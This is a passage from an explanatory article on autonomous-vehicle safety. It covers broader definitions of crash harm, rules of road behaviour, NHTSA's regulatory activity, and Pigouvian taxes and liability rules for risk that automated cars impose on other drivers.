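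They propose a wider definition of loss that includes damage to property and the environment, and other harm to society. They also define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is reducing total risk. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated cars halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If there were 100 deaths a year before, 20 of them pedestrians, there would now be 50, 40 of them pedestrians. A constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule this out despite the lower total.

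Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers can analyse every effect a car might have on surrounding traffic, so they recommend rules of behaviour instead. One such rule might require a car to leave the travel lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, even if the car's software detects no risk of a collision. Like responsibility-sensitive safety, these rules can apply before anyone gets hurt, but they cover only situations someone has thought of.

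US regulators have started to pay attention to this kind of harm. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on safety requirements for how automated cars behave on the road.

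The White House budget office's regulatory agenda lists a planned NHTSA rule on assessing automated driving. NHTSA intends to develop repeatable tests of driving skills, along with metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. UN Regulation 157 already includes a model of a careful driver for a similar purpose. If the new metrics follow police records and count only vehicles in contact, they will miss crashes that an automated car contributes to without contact, as Waymo's comparison does.

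### Charging drivers for risk to others

Economists call the harm that a driver imposes on other people an external cost. Let *x* be how carefully someone drives, *k*(*x*) the cost of that care in time and effort, and *h* the expected harm from crashes. A driver who considers only personal costs minimises the first expression below, while society as a whole does best when the driver minimises the second:

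$$k(x) + h_{\text{self}}(x)$$

$$k(x) + h_{\text{self}}(x) + h_{\text{others}}(x)$$

The first expression leaves out *h*_others, as an ego-only cost does. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, corrects this by charging the driver that amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forcing a gap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20,000 crash between two other cars. The expected harm to others is $20. If waiting for a larger gap costs the operator $5 in lost time, society is better off when the car waits. The operator will wait if it expects to pay the full $20, but it will force the gap if it pays nothing or if a court would assign it only 20 percent of the loss, an expected payment of $4.

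Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, discuss a 2019 proposal by the legal economist Steven Shavell that amounts to a Pigouvian tax on accidents. Shavell meant it for roads where every car is automated. Di and colleagues consider such roads a distant prospect, so they study a mix of automated and human-driven cars, under a rule that divides the loss according to how far each driver fell short of a standard of care. In their model, the manufacturer decides how much to spend on safety, human drivers decide how careful to be, and the lawmaker chooses the liability rule taking both responses into account.

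They find that people may drive less carefully if they think the roads have become safer, an effect economists call moral hazard. They also cite a study of rear-end crashes in which human drivers reacted more slowly and followed more closely as automated cars became more common. A liability rule that made the automated car pay for the whole crash between B and C would encourage such tailgating, because C would pay nothing. Under a tax paid to the state, the automated car and C could both owe the full amount, so each would have a reason to be more careful.

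This idea is difficult to apply to induced crashes. Di and colleagues model encounters between two vehicles, so their results do not cover a third driver who crashes further back. A tax also requires an estimate of the harm to others, which neither company reports nor insurance claims measure well. And because the company pays the tax, it changes how the car drives only if engineers build it into the car's objectives.

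Koopman and Widen also see a moral limit to multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. They think this method works best where it is acceptable to plan on compensating the victims with money. Their example is a car that rolls through stop signs whenever the intersection appears clear. Even if this reduced rear-end crashes and made the roads safer overall, they expect people would still consider the risk unreasonable because the company had automated breaking the law.
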